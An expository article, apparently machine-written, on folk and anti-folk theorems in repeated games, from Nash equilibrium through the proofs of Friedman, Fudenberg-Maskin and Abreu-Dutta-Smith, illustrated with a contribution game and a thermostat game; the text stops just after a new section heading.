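# Folk theorems in repeated games: why so many outcomes are equilibria, and when large populations leave only a few

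## One-shot games, repeated games and two examples

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. In a repeated game, the same people face such a situation again and again. Examples include two petrol stations that set their prices every morning, farmers who share an irrigation channel, and the members of a cartel. Repetition matters because players can react to one another. A station owner who undercuts a rival today may face a price war next week, and that prospect can change the owner's best choice today.

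Game theorists have known since the 1950s that this greatly widens the range of stable outcomes. The *folk theorems* (so called because the first of them circulated for years before anyone published it) show that patient players can settle on almost any outcome, including some far better and some far worse than a single round would produce. From 1980 onward, other theorists looked for conditions under which the extra outcomes vanish. They found such conditions mainly in large groups whose members observe one another imperfectly, and their results are called *anti-folk theorems*.

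### Playing once

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each combination of actions. Wolitzky's (2024) MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, use a partnership as the example. Two partners each choose to work or shirk. If both work, each gets 2. If both shirk, each gets 0. If only one works, the worker gets −1 and the shirker gets 3. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

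A strategy is a player's plan for choosing actions. In a game played once, the plan is either an action or a lottery over actions, called a mixed strategy. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea of stability that the field still uses. A list of strategies, one for each player, "counters" another list if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. A list that counters itself is an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

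Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. He also noted that any two equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs in a two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but that payoffs can differ between equilibria in other games. This difference matters a good deal for repeated games.

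In the partnership, the only equilibrium is for both to shirk. A partner gets more by shirking whether the other works (3 rather than 2) or shirks (0 rather than −1), so shirking is a *dominant* action, one that is best whatever the others do. Both partners would be better off if both worked, but that is not an equilibrium because each could then gain by shirking.

In a game with a single round, nobody can return a favour or punish a slight afterwards, so a combination of actions is stable only if each action is a best reply to the others. The partners may promise each other effort beforehand, but each still gets 1 more by shirking. The literature calls the game played in each round the *stage game* and its Nash equilibria the *one-shot equilibria*.

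### Two examples

The first running example, the *contribution game*, comes from *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026). Each of N players chooses whether to contribute to a common project. A player's payoff is the fraction of players who contribute, minus a fixed amount, here 0.5, if that player contributes. If all ten players in a group contribute, each gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A player who does not contribute while the other nine do gets 0.9, and a lone contributor gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4.

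One more contribution raises the fraction by 1/N, so contributing changes the contributor's own payoff by 1/N − 0.5. This change is zero with two players and negative with three or more, whatever the others do. With three or more players, not contributing is therefore dominant, and in the only one-shot equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. Sugaya and Wolitzky open their paper with David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot, which is roughly this game with a larger group.

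The second example, the *thermostat game*, comes from *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023), a dialogue that the blogger jessicata posted on the forum LessWrong. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The room's temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings, and everyone's payoff is minus that temperature. A prisoner who turns their dial down cools the room for everyone, including themselves. The follow-up post *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* points out that setting 30 is therefore dominant. In the only one-shot equilibrium, the room is at 30 degrees.

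Some readers of the original post complained that suffering is not linear in temperature. This does not change the one-shot solution, because 30 is the best setting whenever a player's payoff falls as the room heats up.

In the contribution game, private and common interests conflict, and the one-shot equilibrium is worse for everyone than universal contribution. In the thermostat game, they don't conflict, and the one-shot equilibrium is the best outcome the prisoners could have. Group size also affects the two games differently. The table shows the price of contributing and how many degrees one player cools the room by turning their dial from 100 to 30.

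| Players | Own loss from contributing | Own effect on the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 23.3 degrees |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7 degrees |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.7 degrees |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.07 degrees |

As the group grows, the private cost of contributing settles near 0.5, while a single player's influence on their own temperature, 70/N degrees, shrinks toward zero. So a member of a huge group still has a solid reason not to contribute but hardly any reason to touch the dial. Much of what theorists can prove about large populations depends on which of these two kinds of game the players are in.

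### Playing again and again

In a repeated game the same players play the same stage game in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no fixed end. A strategy is now a complete contingency plan, which names an action for every history that could occur, including those that never do. Each round of the partnership has four possible outcomes, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible histories after four rounds, and a strategy must name an action for each of them.

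To compare endless streams of payoffs, players need some way of weighing the present against the future. The usual one is a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, the weight on the next round relative to this one. If a player receives u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, the value of the stream is

(1−δ) Σ δ^t u_t = (1−δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1−δ in front makes the weights add up to 1, so payoffs in the repeated game and the stage game are on the same scale, as Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*. A player who gets 0.5 in every round has a repeated-game payoff of 0.5.

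When δ = 0.9, the first round has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. In the ten-player contribution game, a player who gets 0.9 once, by holding back while everyone else contributes, and 0 ever after has a stream worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, less than the 0.5 from steady universal contribution. At δ = 0.2 the same stream is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, more than the 0.5 from steady contribution. Players with δ close to 1 are called *patient*. The first ten rounds carry about 65 per cent of the total weight at δ = 0.9 and about 10 per cent at δ = 0.99.

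Besides impatience, δ can represent the probability that the game continues after each round. If players care equally about every round that takes place, they still rank streams by the same formula, and the game lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds at δ = 0.9 and a hundred at δ = 0.99. Both thermostat posts instead use the long-run average payoff, without discounting, but *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) describes discounting as the standard criterion in the economic literature.

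Two bounds limit the payoffs in any equilibrium. The upper bound is that payoffs must be *feasible*, meaning that some mixture of action combinations yields them. Payoffs in a repeated game always meet this condition because they are weighted averages over rounds. For example, suppose the ten players of the contribution game split into two teams of five that contribute in alternate rounds. Half the group contributes in each round and each member bears the cost half the time, so a patient player averages about 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

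Some feasible payoffs require players to coordinate their choices. A couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different concerts can toss a coin, so that each gets their preferred concert half the time and neither ever sits alone. They cannot achieve this by randomizing separately. Theorists often assume that players have a public coin like this. In the thermostat game, everyone receives the same payoff, so the feasible payoffs form a line segment from −100 to −30.

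The lower bound is the *minmax payoff*, the lowest level to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own actions of u_i).

The others may randomise here, which can hold the player to a lower payoff. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the opponent has to commit to heads or tails, the player can match that choice and win 1, but an opponent who tosses the coin holds the player to an average of 0.

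In the contribution game, the worst the others can do to a player is contribute nothing. The player's best reply is to contribute nothing too, so the minmax payoff is 0. In the thermostat game, the other 99 prisoners can all set 100. The remaining prisoner's best reply is 30, which brings the room to (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3 degrees, so the minmax payoff is −99.3.

In a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, no player gets less than their minmax payoff. Each player knows the others' strategies and can choose the best reply in each round, which secures at least that much. Manea adds one exception, for opponents who coordinate through private information that the player lacks. In the contribution game, the minmax payoff and the one-shot payoff are both zero, so repetition cannot make anyone worse off in equilibrium. The prisoners already get the best feasible payoff when they play once, so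 repetition can only hurt them.

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose one person proposes a division of 10 coins and another accepts or refuses it, and both get nothing if it is refused. If the responder plans to refuse anything below 5, the proposer does best to offer 5, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But a responder who was actually offered 3 coins would do better to accept them than to refuse and get nothing. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such plans by requiring that the strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history.

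This stricter standard is why theorists prefer games without a known last round. In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds, both players defect in round ten because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Their choices in round nine then can't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Always defecting is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, a standard result that *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* restates for any known, finite number of rounds.

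### What the players see

Players can react only to what they observe. Wolitzky distinguishes three cases. Under *perfect monitoring*, everyone sees every past action, as when a list of names is published after each round of the contribution game. Under *public monitoring*, everyone sees the same signal, which may be noisy. For example, firms choose how much to produce and then observe one market price, which also depends on a random shock to demand. Under *private monitoring*, each player has their own signal. In the textbook case, firms set prices in secret and see only their own sales, so a bad month may mean that a rival has cut prices or that demand was low.

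A public signal can be perfectly accurate without showing who deviated. If the prisoners in the thermostat game see only the room's temperature, they know exactly how far the average has moved but not whose dial moved it.

Imperfect monitoring also requires adjusting subgame perfection, because players who cannot see past actions do not know exactly which history they are in. Under public monitoring, the usual substitute is the *perfect public equilibrium*, in which players condition their actions only on the shared signals and their strategies form an equilibrium after every sequence of signals.

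### Near-equilibria and mediators

Results about large groups rarely establish an exact Nash equilibrium, so they use two looser notions. One is an *approximate equilibrium*, a profile from which no player can gain more than some small stated amount, ε. In the thermostat game with every dial at 100, a prisoner who turns down to 30 gains 70/N degrees, so this profile is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.7 for a hundred players and ε = 0.07 for a thousand. Universal contribution is not an approximate equilibrium for small ε in a large group, because each contributor could gain 0.5 − 1/N by stopping, and this gain grows with N.

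A *correlated equilibrium* adds a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, so that nobody gains by disobeying. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If both wait, each gets 6; if only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2; if both go, each gets 0. The mediator picks "both wait", "only the first goes" or "only the second goes" with equal probability, and tells each driver only their own part. A driver told to go knows that the other is waiting, so going gives 7 and waiting would give 6. A driver told to wait thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting gives 4 on average and going would give 3.5. Both therefore obey and get 5 each on average, for a total of 10, which is more than in any Nash equilibrium of this game. A mediator makes no difference in the two running examples, because each player has a strictly dominant action and would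 gain by disobeying any recommendation to play something else.

Sugaya and Wolitzky combine the two ideas in what they call ε-myopic play. They take the most that each player could gain by replacing recommended actions with others, average it over all players, and require the average to be at most ε. At ε = 0 this gives exactly the correlated equilibria. For positive ε the requirement is weak, since a few players may have a lot to gain. If ten people out of a thousand contribute in the contribution game, each of the ten could gain 0.499 by stopping, but the average gain across all thousand is only about 0.005.

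### What repetition cannot take away

If every player plays their part of a one-shot equilibrium in every round, whatever has happened before, the result is an equilibrium of the repeated game. A player who switches to any other plan still faces the others' equilibrium actions in every round, because the others ignore history. No reply to those actions earns more in a round than the equilibrium reply. The deviator therefore gains in no round, so the weighted average of their payoffs cannot rise.

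The argument works from any point in the game onward, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. It does not depend on the size of δ, the number of players or what they can observe. The online notes *Repeated Games* state the theorem for any sequence of one-shot equilibria, so the players need not play the same one in every round.

So a group in the contribution game can go forever without contributing, however patient its members are and however well they know one another, and the prisoners can stay at 30 degrees forever. Repeating a game keeps all its one-shot equilibria and can add new ones, in which players' actions depend on earlier play. In the 1950s, game theorists began to study how many equilibria repetition adds.

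## The folk theorems and their proofs, 1950s to 1994

The first folk theorem has no single discoverer. Several game theorists of the 1950s suspected that rational players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if the game went on long enough, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the idea in their 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*. The name comes from the idea's resemblance to folklore, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a survey of the work of that year's economics laureates.

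The economist Schelling had made the point in words in 1956. He wrote that many agreements hold only because the parties expect further dealings that are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. He added that people with no future together can create one by dividing a single bargain into small steps. Game theorists did not yet have the tools to prove either claim.

Aumann, a mathematician, gave the first precise statement and proof in 1959, for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. His theorem was stronger than the folk version because it also covered deviations by groups. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can switch strategies together so that every member gains. This rules out some outcomes that the ordinary folk theorem allows. In the repeated contribution game, it is a Nash equilibrium for all ten players never to contribute, but not a strong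 one, since all ten could start contributing together and go from 0 to 0.5 each. Universal contribution can still be sustained in a strong equilibrium. If nine players deviate, the tenth can stop contributing, which leaves the nine with at most 0.4 each, and smaller groups get less. But some games have no strong equilibrium, and later work mostly considered deviations by one player at a time.

### Punishing forever

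Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the basic theorem for players who discount the future. For any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player i a payoff v_i strictly above their minmax payoff m_i, if the players are patient enough, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player i averages exactly v_i.

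In the proof, the players play actions that yield these payoffs, using the public coin if only a mixture yields them. Without a coin, they can come as close as they like by switching between combinations of actions over time. If one player j deviates, the others hold j to the minmax payoff in every later round. If several players deviate at once, everyone ignores it, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand one deviator at a time.

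Let b_j be the most that player j can get in any single round. A deviator gets at most b_j once and m_j ever after, so deviating does not pay if

v_j ≥ (1−δ) b_j + δ m_j, which means δ ≥ (b_j − v_j)/(b_j − m_j).

Since v_j is larger than m_j, the fraction is below 1, and a high enough δ satisfies the condition for every player at once. No Nash equilibrium gives anyone less than their minmax payoff, so the only cases left open are those in which some player gets exactly that payoff.

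In the thermostat game, suppose the hundred prisoners all set 99 and respond to any deviation by setting 100 forever. A prisoner who turns down to 30 cools the room to 98.31 degrees for one round, but afterward can never get it below 99.3. Deviating doesn't benefit the prisoner if δ ≥ 0.69/0.99, or about 0.70. So moderately patient prisoners can be in a Nash equilibrium at 99 degrees, although all of them would prefer 30.

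The prisoners have a reason not to carry out this threat. Once someone has deviated, the other 99 are supposed to stay at 100 forever. Each of them could cool the room by 0.7 degrees in every round by turning down to 30, and the plan does not punish them for it, since it only continues the punishment of the original deviator. The plan is a Nash equilibrium only because nobody deviates in the first place, so nobody ever has to carry out the punishment. Subgame perfection, an idea from the economist Reinhard Selten, rules out such threats. Sorin (2023) recounts how later folk theorems built on it.

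### Friedman's return to the one-shot equilibrium

In 1971 the economist James Friedman found a simple way round the problem for some payoffs. If anyone deviates, the players go back to a one-shot equilibrium and stay there. This threat is credible because, as the previous section showed, playing a one-shot equilibrium forever is always an equilibrium of the repeated game. Nobody has to make a sacrifice to carry it out. If player i gets e_i in the one-shot equilibrium, the condition on patience is the same as before with e_i in place of m_i:

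δ ≥ (b_i − v_i)/(b_i − e_i).

In the partnership, each partner gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk, while a partner who shirks when the other works gets 3. The condition is then δ ≥ 1/3.

Friedman claimed only that his strategies form a Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out, but the strategies are also subgame-perfect. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) attach Friedman's name to the general folk theorem in *Test-then-Punish*, but his theorem covers only payoffs that give every player more than some one-shot equilibrium does.

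The contribution game suits this method well. Suppose all N players contribute until someone fails to, after which nobody ever contributes again. A player who goes along with the plan gets 0.5 in every round. A player who holds back gets the other players' contributions once, (N−1)/N = 1 − 1/N, and 0 from then on. Going along is at least as good if

0.5 ≥ (1−δ)(1 − 1/N), which means δ ≥ 1 − 0.5/(1 − 1/N).

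The threshold for δ is 0.44 for ten players and 0.495 for a hundred, and it stays below 0.5 however large the group. If δ is the chance that the project continues after each round, a group of any size can keep everyone contributing when that chance is one half, so that the project lasts two rounds on average.

This holds even though one contribution matters little in a large group, because everyone sees what everyone else does. If one name is missing from the published list, all the others stop contributing, so a deviator loses 0.5 in every later round whether the group has ten members or a million. The gain from holding back grows with N but never exceeds 0.5.

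Group size can matter a great deal under perfect monitoring in other games. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of n identical firms that sell the same product to customers who buy only from the cheapest. If all charge the monopoly price, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes nearly all of that profit for one round, after which the others cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit. The firms can sustain the monopoly price only if 1/n ≥ 1−δ, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

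| Players | Patience needed in the contribution game | Patience needed to keep up the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.999 |

The difference is in what the players share. As more firms join, each firm's portion of a fixed profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same, whereas a contributor's 0.5 does not shrink as the group grows.

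Friedman's threat supports other outcomes besides universal contribution. Suppose nine of the ten players contribute in every round and the tenth never does. The nine get 0.4 each per round and the tenth gets 0.9. A contributor who stops gets 0.8 once and then 0, so this is an equilibrium if δ ≥ 0.5. If six players always contribute and four never do, the six get 0.1 each and the four get 0.6, which is an equilibrium if δ ≥ 0.8. Five regular contributors are too few, because they would get 0, the same as in the one-shot equilibrium. But two teams of five can take turns contributing if δ is at least about 0.55, because each team benefits from the other's contributions in the next round without contributing itself.

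In the contribution game, the one-shot equilibrium payoff equals the minmax payoff, so Friedman's theorem covers every outcome that the general theorem does. In the thermostat game it covers none, because no feasible outcome is better than the one-shot equilibrium. Many games fall in between. For example, firms that choose quantities make some profit in the one-shot equilibrium, but they could threaten to flood the market until profits vanish. A theory of what such threats can achieve needs punishments that are credible even though they hurt the punishers.

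### Punishing the punishers

Aumann and Lloyd Shapley (1976), and independently Ariel Rubinstein in the late 1970s, solved the problem for players who do not discount the future. The other players punish a deviator only long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating. Anyone who fails to take part is punished in turn, for long enough to make shirking unprofitable, and so is anyone who shirks on that punishment. When players care only about their long-run average payoff, a finite punishment does not lower that average for the punishers, so the chain of punishments can continue without limit.

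With discounting, the chain can break. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with two players who each choose C or D. If both play C, each gets 1, and if both play D, each gets −1. If only one plays D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Playing C is dominant, and the minmax payoff is 0, because a player whose opponent plays D can get at most 0. By the folk theorem, the players should be able to average 0.5 by using a public random draw to have both play C three quarters of the time and D one quarter of the time. Both would do better by always playing C, but 0.5 is still above the minmax payoff. In a D round, a player can gain 1 by playing C instead.

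In the chain of threats at δ = 0.99, the opponent has to play D for 3 rounds, giving the deviator 0, to cancel the gain of 1. This costs the opponent 2 in each round, so the opponent will do it only if refusing would bring 18 rounds of punishment. Whoever carries out those 18 rounds must in turn be threatened with 187. But a player who must take −2 for 187 rounds would rather have 1 now and 0 forever, so no threat is long enough to make anyone carry out that punishment. A higher δ adds a few links, but Fudenberg and Maskin show that the chain breaks down in this way for every δ below 1.

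Their remedy for two players punishes both at once. After either player deviates, both spend a fixed number of rounds playing the action that holds down the other's payoff, and then they return to the original plan. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. In the example, a single round in which both play D is enough. A player who refuses gets 0 instead of −1 in that round, a gain of 1, but the punishment then restarts and the player gets −1 instead of the usual 0.5 in the next round, a loss of 1.5. A player gains nothing by refusing if 1.5δ ≥ 1, so the arrangement works for any δ of at least 2/3. The same calculation applies to a deviation from the coin's instruction in a D round.

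The same idea proves the theorem for any two-player game. During the punishment, each player minmaxes the other, so a player who deviates gets at most the minmax payoff in that round and restarts the punishment. The punishment must be long enough to deter deviations from the plan but short enough that the whole future, punishment included, is still worth more than the minmax payoff. If the players are patient enough, some length meets both conditions.

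The thermostat game has a hundred players instead of two, but the method still works because setting every dial to 100 punishes all the prisoners at once. Suppose everyone sets 99, and after any deviation everyone sets 100 for one round and then returns to 99. A prisoner who turns down to 30 cools the room now by 0.69 degrees on the normal path, or by 0.7 degrees during the punishment. Either way, the deviation starts a new punishment, which makes the next round 1 degree hotter than it would have been. So for any δ of at least 0.7, the threat is credible and a room at 99 degrees is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome.

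### Rewarding the punishers

With three or more players, there may be no combination of actions that keeps every player at or below their minmax payoff at the same time. Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem covers this case and is what people usually mean by the perfect folk theorem. The strategies in their proof have three phases, which are easiest to follow if every player's minmax payoff is set to 0.

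On the *agreed path*, the players take the actions that yield the target payoffs. If player j deviates, a *punishment phase* begins, in which the others hold j to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, K. The *aftermath* follows and lasts forever. In it, j gets a positive payoff w_j that is lower than j's target payoff, and each other player i gets w_i + ε, slightly more than the w_i that i would get in the aftermath of i's own deviation. If anyone deviates during the punishment or the aftermath, the punishment phase starts again against that player.

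To check such a plan, it is enough to show that no player gains by departing once and then returning to the rules. For example, suppose that each of three players has a target payoff of 0.4 and can never get more than 1 in a round. Suppose also that each punisher loses 2 per round during a punishment, and that afterward the culprit gets 0.2 and the others get 0.25.

A player who deviates from the agreed path gets at most 1 in that round, then 0 for K rounds, then 0.2 forever in the aftermath. Even 0.2 in every round is better than this for a patient player if 0.2 × (K+1) is more than 1, so K = 5 is enough. The same calculation shows that a patient player who has already deviated doesn't gain by deviating again during the aftermath.

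A punished player's best reply is to accept the punishment. The others hold this player to 0, so any other action yields at most 0, restarts the punishment and postpones the payoff of 0.2.

The hard case is getting punishers to carry out the punishment. A punisher who refuses gets at most 1 now, then 0 for five rounds, then 0.2 forever. One who complies gets −2 for five rounds and then 0.25 forever. Refusing therefore gains about 11 in the short run but loses 0.05 in every later round. At δ = 0.99, the 0.05 bonus is worth about 5 in total, so punishers refuse and the plan fails. At δ = 0.999 it is worth about 50, so they comply. The threshold is about δ = 0.995. Some δ is always high enough, because the value of a permanent bonus, ε/(1−δ), grows without limit as δ approaches 1, while the loss from a punishment of fixed length does not. The new proof uses a permanent reward, however small,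 in place of the endless chain of threats with its ever longer punishments.

Punishments that involve chance are a complication because players can see an action but not whether it was chosen at random. In matching pennies, a player has to toss a coin to hold the opponent to 0, but a punisher who prefers heads might always choose it. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by adjusting each punisher's later payoffs to the action taken, so that all the actions in the lottery are worth the same to the punisher. Capitaine and colleagues instead have players run a statistical test on the actions they observe and begin to punish when the record no longer fits the agreed odds. A later section covers the wider problem of noisy observation.

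### When players cannot be rewarded separately

For each possible culprit, the players need an outcome to follow the punishment that is better for all the punishers but not for the culprit. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this with a condition they call *full dimensionality*, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid body, so that from a point inside it one can move in any direction, including one that raises two players' payoffs and leaves the third's unchanged.

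Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show that the folk theorem can fail without their full-dimensionality condition. In their example, three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if they choose alike and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. The folk theorem would therefore allow patient players to average 0.1 in equilibrium, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 0.25, however close the discount factor δ is to 1.

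The proof takes two steps. First, whatever the three players are doing in a given round, at least one of them can get 0.25 or more by changing only their own action. Each player chooses the first action with some probability, and at least two of these three probabilities must lie on the same side of one half, say at one half or above. The remaining player can then choose the first action, and all three match with a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

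Second, let w be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, or the limit that such payoffs approach if none is lowest. In any equilibrium, the player just described could take 0.25 now, and however the others respond, the continuation is an equilibrium that gives at least w. That player's payoff is therefore at least 0.25(1−δ) + δw, and so is everyone else's, because all payoffs are the same. Since equilibrium payoffs can be as close to w as one likes, w ≥ 0.25(1−δ) + δw, which simplifies to w ≥ 0.25.

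With no discounting (δ = 1), the theorem of Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein does apply to this game, and an average of 0.1 is an equilibrium payoff. The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore jumps when δ reaches 1, so results for perfectly patient players do not always approximate those for very patient players.

The three players in the example have identical interests, so punishing one of them punishes them all, and rewarding the punishers also rewards the culprit. Full dimensionality excludes such games, but it also excludes many games where the folk theorem still holds. Suppose that three players always divide a fixed pie, so that their payoffs add up to 1. The feasible payoffs form a triangle, which has two dimensions instead of three, and nobody can raise two players' shares while keeping the third player's share the same. But the proof doesn't require that. The players can agree that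 the division after a deviation by the first player is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), after one by the second (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and after one by the third (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Each player is then worse off after their own deviation than after anyone else's, which is all the proof requires.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, turned this observation into a theorem. Two players have *equivalent utilities* if one player's payoff is always a fixed number plus a positive multiple of the other's, so that they rank all outcomes and all lotteries over outcomes the same way. If no two players have equivalent utilities, the perfect folk theorem holds. They also proved that, provided no player is indifferent among all outcomes, this condition is equivalent to the existence of a separate penalty outcome for each player, as in the pie example.

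Their version of the proof keeps the three phases but makes the length of the punishment random. After each round of punishment, the players continue it with a fixed probability and otherwise move on to the aftermath. They also correct a small error in Fudenberg and Maskin's argument, which did not cover target payoffs on the lower edge of the feasible set.

The condition is close to the weakest possible. If no combination of actions can push two players down to their lowest attainable payoffs at once, the folk theorem fails whenever two players have equivalent utilities. The thermostat game does not meet this proviso, because the setting that hurts one prisoner most hurts all of them most. The 99-degree room is therefore subgame-perfect even though the prisoners' payoffs are identical. Abreu and colleagues note that the argument for two players extends to symmetric games like this one without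 any condition on the payoffs. For patient prisoners, every temperature from 30 degrees up to just below 99.3 is therefore an equilibrium outcome.

Quan Wen extended the folk theorem to games that fail the condition. A player's *effective minmax payoff* is the lowest level to which the others can hold that player when anyone with equivalent utilities may make the best reply instead. In the game of three matching players it is 0.25, the lower bound that Fudenberg and Maskin found. In the thermostat game it is −99.3, the same as the ordinary minmax payoff. Wen proved that patient players can reach any feasible payoffs above these levels and that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives any player less.

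### A known last round

All these proofs assume that there is always a chance of another round. If the players know which round will be the last and the stage game has only one equilibrium, cooperation unravels from the last round back to the first, as in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma of the previous section.

In the contribution game, ten players who know that their project will end after exactly a million rounds never contribute in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the project instead has a 45 per cent chance of continuing after each round, all ten can contribute in equilibrium for as long as it lasts, even though it lasts fewer than two rounds on average.

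Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that the unravelling depends on the stage game having only one equilibrium payoff. The two partners from the previous section can illustrate this if each may also walk out. A partner who walks out gets −2 whatever the other does, and a partner who stays while the other leaves gets −3. Both shirking is still a one-shot equilibrium, worth 0 to each. Both walking out is now another, worth −2 to each, because staying while the other leaves would be worse.

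The last round can now serve as a reward or a punishment. In a two-round partnership, the partners can both work in the first round, then both shirk in the second if both worked and both walk out otherwise. A partner who shirks in the first round gains 1 but loses 2 in the second, so the plan is subgame-perfect if δ ≥ 1/2. Over a hundred rounds, patient partners can work for ninety-nine and shirk only in the last, for an average of 1.98 out of a possible 2. Any punishment they would have to carry out is itself an equilibrium.

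The general proof works the same way. In the closing rounds, the players cycle through one another's favourite one-shot equilibria. If someone deviates shortly before the end, the players switch to that player's least favourite one-shot equilibrium for those rounds. If someone deviates earlier, there is time for the punishments and rewards that Fudenberg and Maskin use. The number of closing rounds does not have to grow with the length of the game, so in a long enough game they barely affect average payoffs, and the players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoff above the minmax level. Besides the dimension condition, the theorem requires every player to have at least two different one-shot equilibrium payoffs.

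Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that one player with two such payoffs may be enough to start the process. In Smith's three-player example, players 1 and 2 always get 2 in the one-shot equilibria, while player 3 gets 2 in some and 3 in others. The threat of getting 2 instead of 3 in the final rounds can therefore make player 3 choose an unattractive action just before them. When player 3 does so, the other two players' best replies to each other give player 2 only 1. Player 2 then also has something to lose, so players 2 and 3 together can threaten player 1. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game lasts at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only if it lasts at least 19.

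If the process never reaches some player, that player gets the one-shot payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, for every finite length and every δ. As the game gets longer, either the folk theorem holds or some players still get only their one-shot payoff, as in the contribution game with three or more players.

Infinite repetition does not guarantee a folk theorem either. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor δ starts near 1 and drifts down towards 1/2. Mutual cooperation gives 2, mutual defection gives 0, and a cooperator whose partner defects gets −3. If the lone defector gets 5, the only equilibrium payoff is 0, even when the drift is so slow that the players are extremely patient for a very long time. If the lone defector gets 4, every feasible payoff above the minmax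 level is an equilibrium payoff. By Friedman's formula, cooperation in the first case needs a δ of at least 3/5, and δ eventually falls below that. From then on nobody cooperates, so cooperation unravels backwards, as it does from a known last round. In the second case the threshold is exactly 1/2, and δ never falls below it.

They conclude that the length of the game matters less than whether players can still be threatened with punishment in its late stages. A small probability that a player is irrational and will punish others regardless of their own losses is enough to create such a threat, as Fudenberg and Maskin showed, following the work of David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can also survive if players accept an approximate equilibrium, because the gain from defecting once at the end is tiny when averaged over a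 long game.

### What the theorems do and do not establish

A folk theorem starts with a given stage game, including its number of players, and a target payoff, and then provides a level of patience sufficient for that target in that game. Payoffs close to the minmax level usually need more patience, as the 0.8 for six contributors against the 0.44 for ten illustrates. The theorem gives no single bound for all games, so it does not cover a group that grows while δ stays the same. At δ = 0.9, for example, Friedman's threat can sustain the monopoly price among ten firms but not among eleven.

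The proofs in this section also assume that every player sees every action, or can at least tell who has deviated from the plan. There are versions for players who observe one another's actions with noise, but they need further conditions, which a later section covers.

The theorems also do not identify which equilibrium will occur. They show that there is a plan no player would want to abandon if the others follow it, but not how the players would find such a plan or agree on one of the many. Playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round is still an equilibrium. For the same ten people with the same δ, universal contribution and no contribution are both equilibria.

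Finally, the standard theorems describe payoffs averaged over the whole game, and Rasmusen (1992) examined what they imply for observable behaviour. Subgame perfection rules out hardly any behaviour over a finite number of rounds. Suppose one member of the group of ten contributes alone for the first hundred rounds, losing 0.4 each time, while the other nine contribute nothing. After that, all ten contribute forever. Any departure from this plan ends all contributions. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.992. An economist who watched only the first hundred rounds would see one person losing money every round, but would have no grounds for calling anyone in the group irrational.

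## What the many equilibria do to prediction, 1986 to 2026

The previous section showed that a hundred patient prisoners can keep their room at 99 degrees by responding to any deviation with one round at 100. The same calculation works for any temperature and any number of prisoners, and gives the full range of outcomes a forecaster would have to allow for.

### The thermostat game at every size

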